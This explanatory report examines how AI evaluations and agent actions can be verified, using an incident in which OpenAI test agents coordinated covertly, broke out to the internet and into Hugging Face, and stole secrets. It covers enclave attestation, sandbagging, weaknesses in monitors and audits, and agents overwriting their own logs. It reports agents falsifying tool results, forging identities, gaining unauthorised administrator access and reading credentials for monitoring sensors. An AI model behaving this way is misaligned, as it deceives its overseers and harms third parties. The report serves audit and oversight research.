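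The investigators used a second record, the board, to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. They took a random sample of 100 messages, excluding file transfers, and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They found it for 93. For six more, they could identify the likely author but not the action, in some cases because the transcript ended too early or a reset had removed that part. They could not trace the remaining message. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself.

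The board could also have been tampered with. Agents tried to edit or delete messages, and although the investigators saw none succeed, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Agents could also post under each other's names. After one did so by accident, at least 19 agents published keys on 13 July and began signing messages, 429 in all by the end of the day. The signatures showed that messages came from the same key, but nothing established who had first claimed the name. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

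The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in the output of a command. When they tested the method by hiding known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The method also depends on tool results, a kind of entry that some agents had learned to falsify.

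A bigger weakness is that AI did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its search for falsified tool calls missed several cases they already knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the message board, so 96 is a minimum. Subtler falsifications would have been harder to find, though the investigators argue that if any agent had managed a seamless one, they would expect to have seen cruder attempts first.

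GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. This method could fail badly if the models were deliberately covering for one another. Using another developer's model for part of the work would have been a useful check.

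### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Six closely resembled questions the investigators had earlier proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. The investigation also excluded earlier message boards during training and the later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had locked away the research model behind most of the activity, so the investigators could not run it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, compared with more than a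 hundred in the private version.

Critics objected to nearly all of this. Some thought the team was too small and the period too short, and found it unacceptable to rely on a model that had taken part. Others argued that a report isn't independent if the company under investigation can redact it and refuse to invite the same investigators back. Another view was that the investigators should have publicly withdrawn when they couldn't get transcripts from the period when the agents first began to cooperate.

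Wijk and colleagues concede that they wanted to avoid discouraging companies from allowing such investigations, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment beyond the computing credits, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it. OpenAI also invited them back twice when they complained of gaps, and the last visit led to the discovery of the falsified tool calls.

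The objections are strongest against general conclusions about how OpenAI's models behave, but the report draws none. They weaken the falsification figures less. A company protecting its reputation would have reason to withhold bad transcripts but no reason to add them, so selective disclosure would mean the true number is higher than 96.

The investigators could not tell from the transcripts whether OpenAI had withheld or edited anything. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign to the contrary. If OpenAI had given an outside party a hash of each transcript in July, the investigators could have checked for later edits themselves.

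## Proving that a reported evaluation was the one run

Even an unaltered transcript doesn't prove which model or which version of a test produced it. A developer can get a better result without editing any record by testing a different version of the model, dropping the hardest questions or changing the settings, and then publishing the genuine score under a misleading description.

Settings alone can change a score considerably. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta has published, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It answered 58.9% of questions correctly when the prompt contained only the question. The published figure, from prompts that also contained five worked examples, was 66.7%. A version compressed to fit a smaller machine scored 51.4%. A tester could honestly report any of these figures, so a reader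 who sees only one needs to know how it was obtained.

An outsider could check a reported evaluation by repeating it, but the developer won't release its valuable weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to share its questions because they lose their value if they leak into the next model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its questions secret.

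### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. An administrator who copies the memory should get only encrypted data.

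The chip also has a private signing key, which it uses to show outsiders what is running. The key is derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The chip then signs the resulting hashes to produce a statement called an attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips' public keys, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The person checking can rule out an old attestation by supplying a random number that the new one must contain.

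A hash is of little use to someone who doesn't know which program it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the source code and building the program so that the result is always an identical file. Anyone can then rebuild it and compare hashes. This doesn't work for the chip's lowest-level software, whose source code manufacturers keep private, but anyone relying on the signature already has to trust the manufacturer.

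### How an attested audit runs

Schnabl and colleagues built their protocol on these features:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and on the audit code, which puts the questions to the model and scores the answers.
2. An enclave starts, creates a pair of keys and publishes an attestation that includes its public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the code and questions, so that only the enclave can open them.
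4. The enclave hashes everything it has received and runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area from which neither the model nor the audit code should be able to interfere with the rest.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties the hashes to a single overall score. The enclave publishes it in a public log and shuts down.

An outsider can then check the chip's signature and compare the hashes with those of the enclave software, the agreed test and the model the developer claims to have tested, without seeing the weights or the questions. The model comparison is possible only if the developer has published the model's hash or given it to someone the outsider trusts.

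The signed statement has to include the score. The paper's text includes it, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes and publishes the score separately, apparently by mistake. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, the attestations would be valid, but a developer could attach any score to them.

### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon cloud service, using ordinary processor cores instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. Schnabl and colleagues used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and compressed each weight to 4 bits to save memory. They ran 500 prompts each from MMLU, ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies) and a summarising task. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on the same number of cores without an enclave, and an uncompressed one on a GPU.

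| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU answers correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these rates, a test that needs a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and cost $58. The GPU would finish it in under an hour and a half for $1.20, so the enclave is about 48 times as expensive. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times covers only the move from a GPU to ordinary cores. Using an enclave multiplies the cost by another 2.2 because it requires renting a larger machine.

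The enclave itself had little effect on the scores. Most of the gap between the enclave and GPU scores came from compressing the model and giving it less room for text. Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with built-in enclave support could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

### A commercial model in 2026

Trask and colleagues have since run a commercial model on such a GPU. They loaded Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on Google's cloud that combined an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100. AVERI, an AI-auditing non-profit, tested it with unpublished questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had been given before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of prompts on harmful content. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data.

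The paper shows that the arrangement works, but it reports no scores, so the public has nothing to verify about the model. Its figure of less than 5% extra computing comes from an Nvidia article, not from a measurement in the pilot. The team found legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than the extra computing.

The pilot protects the questions more convincingly than it guards against a dishonest developer. With an enclave, cheating is supposed to require collusion between the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer. In the pilot, Google was both the developer under test and the cloud provider, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Some of Google's code was closed to inspection, and outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system to check its hash. Trask and colleagues disclose all this, and AVERI accepted the setup. A regulator who suspected Google would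 want someone else to run the machine and verify the attestation.

Scale is another limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fit on one H100, but the largest models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues leave multi-chip setups for later work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes running large models entirely inside enclaves as impractical because of memory limits and slower performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is less pessimistic but still classes the use of enclaves on AI chips for regulation as needing research and development.

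### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof offers the same kind of assurance mathematically, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer or guard a machine. It lets a checker confirm that a computation was done correctly without seeing the secret data that went into it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zkSNARKs, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check, to model testing. The developer fixes the weights without disclosing them, runs the model on a public test set and produces a proof, which anyone can check, that those weights gave those answers.

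Whoever makes the proof has to do a lot of extra computing, because every multiplication inside the model has to become part of it. Schnabl and colleagues describe the approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls its cost "prohibitive". Both papers favour enclaves, so their comparisons may be biased, but South and colleagues also acknowledge that the computing needed varies with the model. If the proof took a hundred times as much computing as the test, proving a $1.20 GPU run would cost $120, which is affordable. At ten thousand times, it would cost $12,000. These figures are for a model with only 8 billion weights.

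The zero-knowledge proofs in South and colleagues' design hide the model's weights but use public test questions, which a developer could have trained on, while an enclave can hide both the weights and the questions. For a small model and a test that doesn't need to be secret, a zero-knowledge proof is the stronger evidence, since no physical attack on a chip can forge it.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

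An attestation covers one run, and the developer may have done others. Schnabl and colleagues ran the compressed model on MMLU three times, once in the enclave and twice outside it on different numbers of cores. It scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, and they attributed the differences to randomness in how the model generates its answers. A developer who attested three such runs and published only the best could report 52.6% with a genuine signature. The gain could be larger if the developer chose among different models. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues' finding that one leading developer tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the top scorer.

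The protocol provides a partial remedy because the enclave publishes its first attestation before it receives the weights. If the log is complete, an auditor can look for audits that began but never produced a published score. Secret questions also help, because the auditor has to supply them for every run and can therefore count the runs. Neither measure stops a developer from testing variants privately on similar questions and submitting only the best one.

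The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research by van der Weij and colleagues showing that language models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. The enclave would still accurately attest the resulting score. Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, but not from noticing that a prompt looks like an exam. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way until 2015. The instruments worked and the cars tested were the ones on sale, but their software detected the test and cut emissions while it lasted.

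The attestation also does not cover everything that happens after the software has loaded. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to alter its weights or test environment, the hash would stop matching and the run would halt. That would require the enclave to keep recomputing the hash during the run. A hash taken only at the start would not reveal that an agent later falsified its tool results, as OpenAI's agents did.

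A developer could also pass the audit with one model and then sell access to another. Schnabl and colleagues address this by having the released model run inside an enclave as well. The enclave compares the hash of the model's weights with the hash in the audit log and shuts down if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the model's audit score. Any retraining changes the hash, so an updated model would need a new audit.

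According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, through which many companies use AI models, yet offers attested answers, although Google and Amazon both rent out enclaves separately. Even with attested answers, a hash of the weights would not cover the instructions, filters and tools that a company puts around its model, unless the enclave measured those as well.

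The protocol has a looser option for models too large for the audit enclave. An enclave compresses the full model and attests that the compressed model came from it, and the audit of the compressed model then counts for both. The attestation proves where the compressed model came from but not that the two models behave alike, and the MMLU results show that they may not.

### The attacks of 2025

All of this evidence depends on the chip resisting tampering by its owner. In 2025 several teams of researchers broke the physical protection of the main commercial enclaves. The last of these attacks, TEE.fail, came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University in October and worked on recent hardware from all three big chipmakers, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports. The attack was cheap and fairly simple, but it required physical access to the machine and control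 of its operating system. SecurityWeek's list of affected technologies includes the Intel protection that the Gemini pilot later relied on. Nvidia's GPU attestation also failed, because it depends on the processor beside the GPU.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD gave a similar answer. This position is defensible for customers mainly worried about remote hackers. It offers little reassurance to a regulator who suspects a developer with its own data centre, because that developer has the access and control the attack needs. Schnabl and colleagues intend their design to withstand physical attackers, so it needs more protection than Intel and AMD promise.

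A successful attack could also leave no trace. A cut seal remains as evidence of tampering, but someone who obtained a chip's signing key could sign an attestation for a test that never took place, and the signature would pass every check. The public log would at least prevent the forger from backdating the attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can rely on whichever they trust. A forger would then have to break all of them to convince everyone. But every extra enclave holds another copy of the weights and questions, so breaking any one of them would expose both. Putting the machine in a building that the developer doesn't control avoids that trade-off, though it would mean trusting whoever guards the building.

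### When a late discovery is tolerable

If a published score is found to be false six months later, the damage is usually reversible. The publisher can correct the ranking, customers can switch to another model, and the developer loses credibility. Some customers will have chosen badly in the meantime, but the risk of exposure still deters developers who expect to publish more scores.

The situation is different when a regulator has already approved a release because of the score. Suppose a company is allowed to release a model on 1 March because an attested test found that it could not help to build a biological weapon. On 1 June, researchers show that the company could have forged the attestation. The regulator has relied on worthless evidence for three months, and must now repeat the test while the public is using the model. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can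 switch it off, but that won't undo any help the model has already given. In terms of the timing test from nuclear safeguards, the harm may have become irreversible during the detection delay.

A score used to approve a release needs stronger protection in advance than a score in a public ranking. For example, the auditor could repeat the evaluation on hardware it controls, then compare the hashes before the release and again on the deployed model. For a public ranking, it would be reasonable to accept a single attestation and correct any errors later.

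### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Six US companies have agreed to hire outside auditors who might check whether a reported evaluation was the one run. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, and in December they set a hiring deadline of 31 December. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

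The companies have not publicly specified which records the auditors will be able to check. The accord's clause on auditors, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), calls for them to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Neither the clause nor the December deadlines mention transcripts, weights or test results. An auditor could fulfil the clause by reviewing a company's testing procedures without confirming that a particular score came from a particular model.

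Access will therefore depend on what each auditor negotiates. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor and what independence requires. Desai argues that evaluators need enough evidence and the freedom to report bad news. These gaps are real, though Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

To verify a reported score, an auditor would need at least hashes of the tested weights, questions and code, a list of every run including abandoned ones, and a way to compare the tested model with the one on sale. None of this requires an enclave if the auditor can watch the test on site. The companies' minimum standards for their safety controls, due by 31 January 2027, could require them to keep these records.

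## Action logs that were read too late: the Hugging Face intrusion

On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff read logs that showed much of what was going wrong. A security tool had flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test, according to OpenAI's incident report. The agents were already using the shared software store as a message board and a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Better tamper evidence would not have changed that advice, because the responders already believed the logs.

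### Three alerts and an intrusion

The times below are in UTC. They come from OpenAI's report, except for the last recorded action, which comes from Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | First security alert; the test continues |
| 5 July | Second alert; OpenAI finds that agents have administrator access to the store, and takes it offline |
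| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who did it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Third alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies realise they are investigating the same incident |

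OpenAI took the second alert much more seriously than the first. Responders revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and reported the flaw to the store's developer. The rebuilt store was online early on 6 July, but within 47 hours agents had found another way through it to the internet. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, although the 27 June responders had identified it. After the repair, OpenAI gave a new group of agents the same impossible tasks, which gave them a reason to look for another flaw.

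The sighting in May came more than six weeks before the break-in, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts it among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. It may have been the most damaging one to miss, because the research model behind most of the intrusion had not yet started training. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used a talk by OpenAI to date the start to 11 June. During training, the model had access to the store and to messages that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI's later review found that agents had occasionally improvised such channels during training and that training had reinforced the habit, so deleting the messages in July could not remove what the model had already learned.

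### Days of delay against 13 hours

Agents gained administrative access to several clusters (groups of machines managed together) less than 13 hours after they were first able to run commands on one Hugging Face worker, a program that processes datasets. The other intervals were much longer.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First alert at OpenAI to first command at Hugging Face | About 14 days |
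| Second alert to first command | Almost 6 days |
| First command to administrative access across clusters | Under 13 hours |
| First command to last recorded action | 46 hours |
| First command to OpenAI's third alert | 7 days 20 hours |
| First command to the link between the two investigations | About 9 days |

OpenAI's first two alerts came early enough to meet the timing standard from nuclear safeguards, because stopping a test takes hours at most and the company had days to do it. After the break-in, both companies were too slow. Hugging Face took about three and a half times as long to end the intrusion as the agents had taken to spread, and OpenAI's next alert took more than 14 times as long.

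The time available was even shorter than 13 hours. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), agents used a stolen credential to gain administrative access to several clusters at 22:43 on 11 July, about six and a half hours after the first command. OpenAI puts this step closer to midnight and describes the access as read-only at first. Hugging Face's best chance to intervene came at 04:38 that day, when an agent first obtained a worker's stored secrets. An alarm then would have left about 18 hours before the agents gained administrative access.

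noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security systems produced alerts but gave them too low a priority, and nobody connected them while the attack was running. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. The timing probably didn't help either, since the agents broke in on a Saturday and Hugging Face cut them off on the Monday. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". All three of OpenAI's alerts also fell on weekends, though OpenAI doesn't blame the delays on that.

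The third alert, at 12:03 on 19 July, concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, while people investigated, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used these credentials, but an intruder who could switch off the sensors might have prevented a fourth alert.

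Some of the agents that day regained administrator access with a stolen signing key. Earlier agents had taken the key on 13 July, in a breach that went undetected, and left it where others could read it. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July 2026, reconstructs 17,613 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. Agents performed 44% of them on 11 July.

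The agents had worked from a machine that belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI, a customer's application hosted by the cloud provider Modal. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine while it was fighting off the intrusion, according to a company summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It then matched them with logs from its own platform. It needed its own logs as well because the agents had full control of the Modal-hosted machine and could have altered or deleted anything on it.

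Hugging Face could not confirm from its own logs what the agents had done on the other machine before they reached its systems. Its account of that period differs from OpenAI's. According to noze's summary, the agents were running commands with full control of the machine from 04:01 on 9 July, but the first case OpenAI confirmed was at 11:34. The earlier time is probably more accurate, since OpenAI lists only what it could confirm.

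Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and ran it on its own machines. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. The evidence had been in the logs throughout, but much of the agents' traffic was encoded, and a plain search found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as Hugging Face found after decoding it.

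The reconstruction established the scope of the damage. The only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets, which apparently contained test problems and solutions. They had read an internal database without changing it, and network logs ruled out bulk copying from it. Published software packages still matched their expected hashes, so users did not have to treat every download as suspect. The logs also gave the company a list of credentials to cancel.

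Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes in its source code. OpenAI reports that an agent modified a private repository and proposed a change, and that somebody then closed the proposal and deleted its branch. Both accounts can be right if the review looked only at what remained in the repository afterwards.

The logs did not identify the attacker. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model it used or who ran it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intrusion had exposed any of its data. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's software store and the same outside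 account.

Each company therefore held part of the proof. If they had compared evidence on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped its tests two days before the worst of the attack on its own systems. That assumes Hugging Face had already noticed the server's name, which neither company has confirmed.

Hugging Face could revoke credentials and rebuild machines, but it could not take back what the agents had copied, including four private code repositories. Revoking a key makes every copy of it useless, but copied source code cannot be disabled this way. Hugging Face also could not find every copy of the attack material. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that outside investigators had recovered from public short links. The links had stayed online for over two months, although the agents had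 tried to delete some of their traces. Hugging Face had not known about these links, but it recognised the contents and had already revoked the keys in them.

Evidence that is read too late to stop an intrusion still has legal uses. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked the company to preserve internal documents.

### What OpenAI changed

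OpenAI first tried to contain the model. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work involving the model family behind most of the intrusion and locked down the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model itself and of models derived from it. It moved the family's saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing their encryption keys. On 29 July staff found and shut down another version, which had little traffic. The earlier sweep had missed it, and a lock-down can cover only the copies that somebody has listed. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models, according to Fortune (2026).

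OpenAI's main change to detection is to run automated monitors on agents' chains of thought and actions during the training and testing of frontier models. It had previously concentrated such monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor's flag, with a page at any hour for the most severe cases. The full detection delay also includes the time the monitor takes to raise the flag.

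Other changes speed up the response. Staff who receive a page may end the experiment, and they are expected to pause it unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt whole classes of tests at once, and a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page, which would be a form of tamper response.

If these rules had applied on 19 July, staff would have received a page by 12:33 and paused the tests by 13:03. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, an hour and 40 minutes later, so the pause would have prevented this if it stopped every agent involved.

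Isolation is meant to prevent an intrusion. High-risk code must now run in its own virtual machine, behind two separate layers of network controls, and may not reach the internet even indirectly through a shared service. OpenAI has also removed the software store from this environment. These barriers are much stronger than the July repairs, which lasted less than two days, but the agents had repeatedly found flaws that nobody knew about. If one barrier fails, the other should at least slow the agents and give the monitors more time.

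OpenAI is also changing how it trains models so that fewer agents attempt such things. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its commercial models reduced attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But about 700 agents took part in the intrusion, and a hundredfold cut would still leave seven, who could pass anything they discovered to the other agents.

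### Would the new monitors have been in time?

OpenAI states that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". If the breach began with the leaked secrets at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. By then agents had been using the internet for 52 hours and the new message board for 36 hours, and they discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought. If staff had taken as long to begin stopping the tests as they did on 19 July, they would still have begun more than 18 hours before the breach.

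The claim is therefore plausible on timing, but it covers only Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran code in the Modal customer's application at 08:30 on 9 July. A page sent one day before the Hugging Face breach would have come 20 hours too late for that customer.

The claim is also about a known incident. OpenAI says that hindsight has improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour, so a monitor that recognises it now may not recognise the next kind. OpenAI also does not say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised. This matters especially in a hacking test, where an agent doing what it should also looks like an attacker. OpenAI points out that its commercial safety filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, but a filter that also flags legitimate attempts gives responders little help. If a monitor watched 20,000 agents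 and wrongly flagged one in a hundred, staff would have to rule out 200 false alarms, each within half an hour.

Paging someone would not have been enough in June, because the responders had an alert, understood much of it and still let the test run. The new rule on pausing addresses that failure more directly than the monitors do. Under the rule, the 27 June alert should have stopped the test, because it was not a false alarm, but only if somebody had classed it as serious. OpenAI is still developing the severity levels. The rule would not have prevented the mistake of 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its tests after a pause without understanding what the agents had been doing. To address that mistake, OpenAI plans to specify who must approve a restart.

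A fairer test of the monitors would use incidents that OpenAI did not use to improve them, and would measure false alarms as well as correct detections. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing, and those incidents may provide suitable material.

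## Audit trails for deployed agents and what the law requires

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face had to reconstruct events from its own logs and from others that the agents could have altered. Any company that lets AI agents act on its systems may face the same task on a smaller scale, for example when an agent deletes a customer's files and nobody remembers approving it. The company may also have to convince a customer, an insurer or a regulator who has no reason to trust its account.

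### One action, from proposal to proof

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, designed a logging system for such disputes. One of their motivating cases is a coding agent from the software company Replit, which deleted a live database in 2025. Their recorder sits between the agent and its tools and captures eight kinds of information about each action. With invented details, the entry for a similar deletion might contain the following:

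| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposes the command "delete table customers" |
| Policy evaluation | The rule on destructive commands, version 12, refers the decision to a person |
| Human approval | The approver's name, the question on the screen and the time of the answer |
| Execution | The exact command that the system ran |
| Effects | 48,000 rows deleted |
| Context | Hashes of the documents the agent had read; the environment is the live system |
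| Code | Hashes of the agent's software and tools |
| Delegation | The other agent that requested the task, with a link to that agent's log |

The entry holds both the proposed command and the executed one, so an investigator can see whether anything changed the command before it ran. The design leaves out the chain of thought because it may contain private or proprietary material and because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

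The recorder then processes the entry in four steps:

1. It writes the eight fields in a standard format, so that the same event always produces the same bytes and therefore the same hash.
2. It can encrypt these contents and store them separately. The log itself receives a short record with the hash of the contents, the time, the tool's name, a sequence number and the hash of the previous record.
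3. After, say, 100 records, it closes the batch, which the paper calls an epoch. It computes a Merkle root for the batch and hashes it together with the previous epoch's result, to get a 32-byte epoch root.
4. It signs the epoch root and publishes it on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single operator can rewrite it.

Suppose the owner of the database disputes the company's account. The company gives an auditor the record of the deletion and its Merkle proof. The auditor recomputes the epoch root, compares it with the published one, and checks that each published root points back to the one before. If both checks pass, the record has not changed since its epoch root was published. To read the contents, the auditor needs a key that decrypts only that entry. The auditor then checks that the decrypted text matches the hash in the record.

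The signature covers a whole epoch, not each entry, so Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that human approvals carry their own signatures. Otherwise, the approver's name is only text supplied by the operator. The auditor must also know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, because a company could otherwise keep two logs under two accounts and show whichever suited it.

### What the tests showed

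The prototype took a median of 48 millionths of a second to record an action, compared with 20 for an ordinary log. About one action in a hundred took 30 thousandths of a second because it closed an epoch and the recorder had to prepare a signature. Each entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272. These figures come from simulated agents, but a replay of 38 real actions by a coding agent showed a similar pattern. The delay would be small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for databases and websites.

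The cost depends mainly on how often the recorder publishes a root and which blockchain it uses. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 transactions on a test network and projected prices from it, assuming one action per second. The cheaper network in the table bundles its transactions before settling them on Ethereum.

| Actions per epoch | Time between roots | Cost per 100,000 actions on Ethereum | On a cheaper linked network |
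|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

At 100 actions per epoch, the cheaper network would cost about $2 a day for an agent that runs continuously. The time between roots matters because an attacker who takes over the machine can still rewrite whatever the recorder has not yet published.

The full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering that the researchers made in a log of 10,000 entries, with no false alarms. A hash chain alone missed only changes to the last entry, but this result overstates the protection a chain gives, because the simulated attacker didn't recompute the later hashes. A competent attacker would, and detecting the changes would then depend on the published roots. The researchers tested the roots separately by recording an alternative version of the log, and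 every epoch that differed failed to match its published root.

Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be a cheaper and simpler place for the roots than a blockchain if the parties have already agreed whom to trust. A company that answers to one regulator, for example, could send its roots to that regulator. A blockchain is useful mainly when two companies' agents have dealt with each other and the companies never agreed whom to trust. It holds only the roots, so if a company loses the log's contents, an auditor can tell that the log existed but cannot read it.

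### Logs within the agent's reach

Ordinary practice is much weaker. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied open-source agents that run on a user's computer and can read files, send messages and run commands. Most such agents keep a plain text log that their own tools can overwrite.

The researchers attacked four agents: OpenClaw, the best known, and three alternatives, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In the attack on the logs, they could send the agent messages but had no direct access to the computer. Within three attempts, they managed to tamper with the log files of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw. This is a poor result for IronClaw, whose developers made security a primary goal, and for NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. Nanobot's log stayed intact, probably because the researchers had switched on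 its sandbox, which is off by default.

Storing hashes elsewhere would not stop an agent from adding false new entries, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The recorder therefore has to run where the agent's tools cannot change it or switch it off.

Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the runtime, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, be able to write to the log, and that the storage be append-only or tamper-evident. This works only if the tools have fewer privileges than the runtime. In many of these agents, they have the same privileges, so a malicious tool can do whatever the runtime can.

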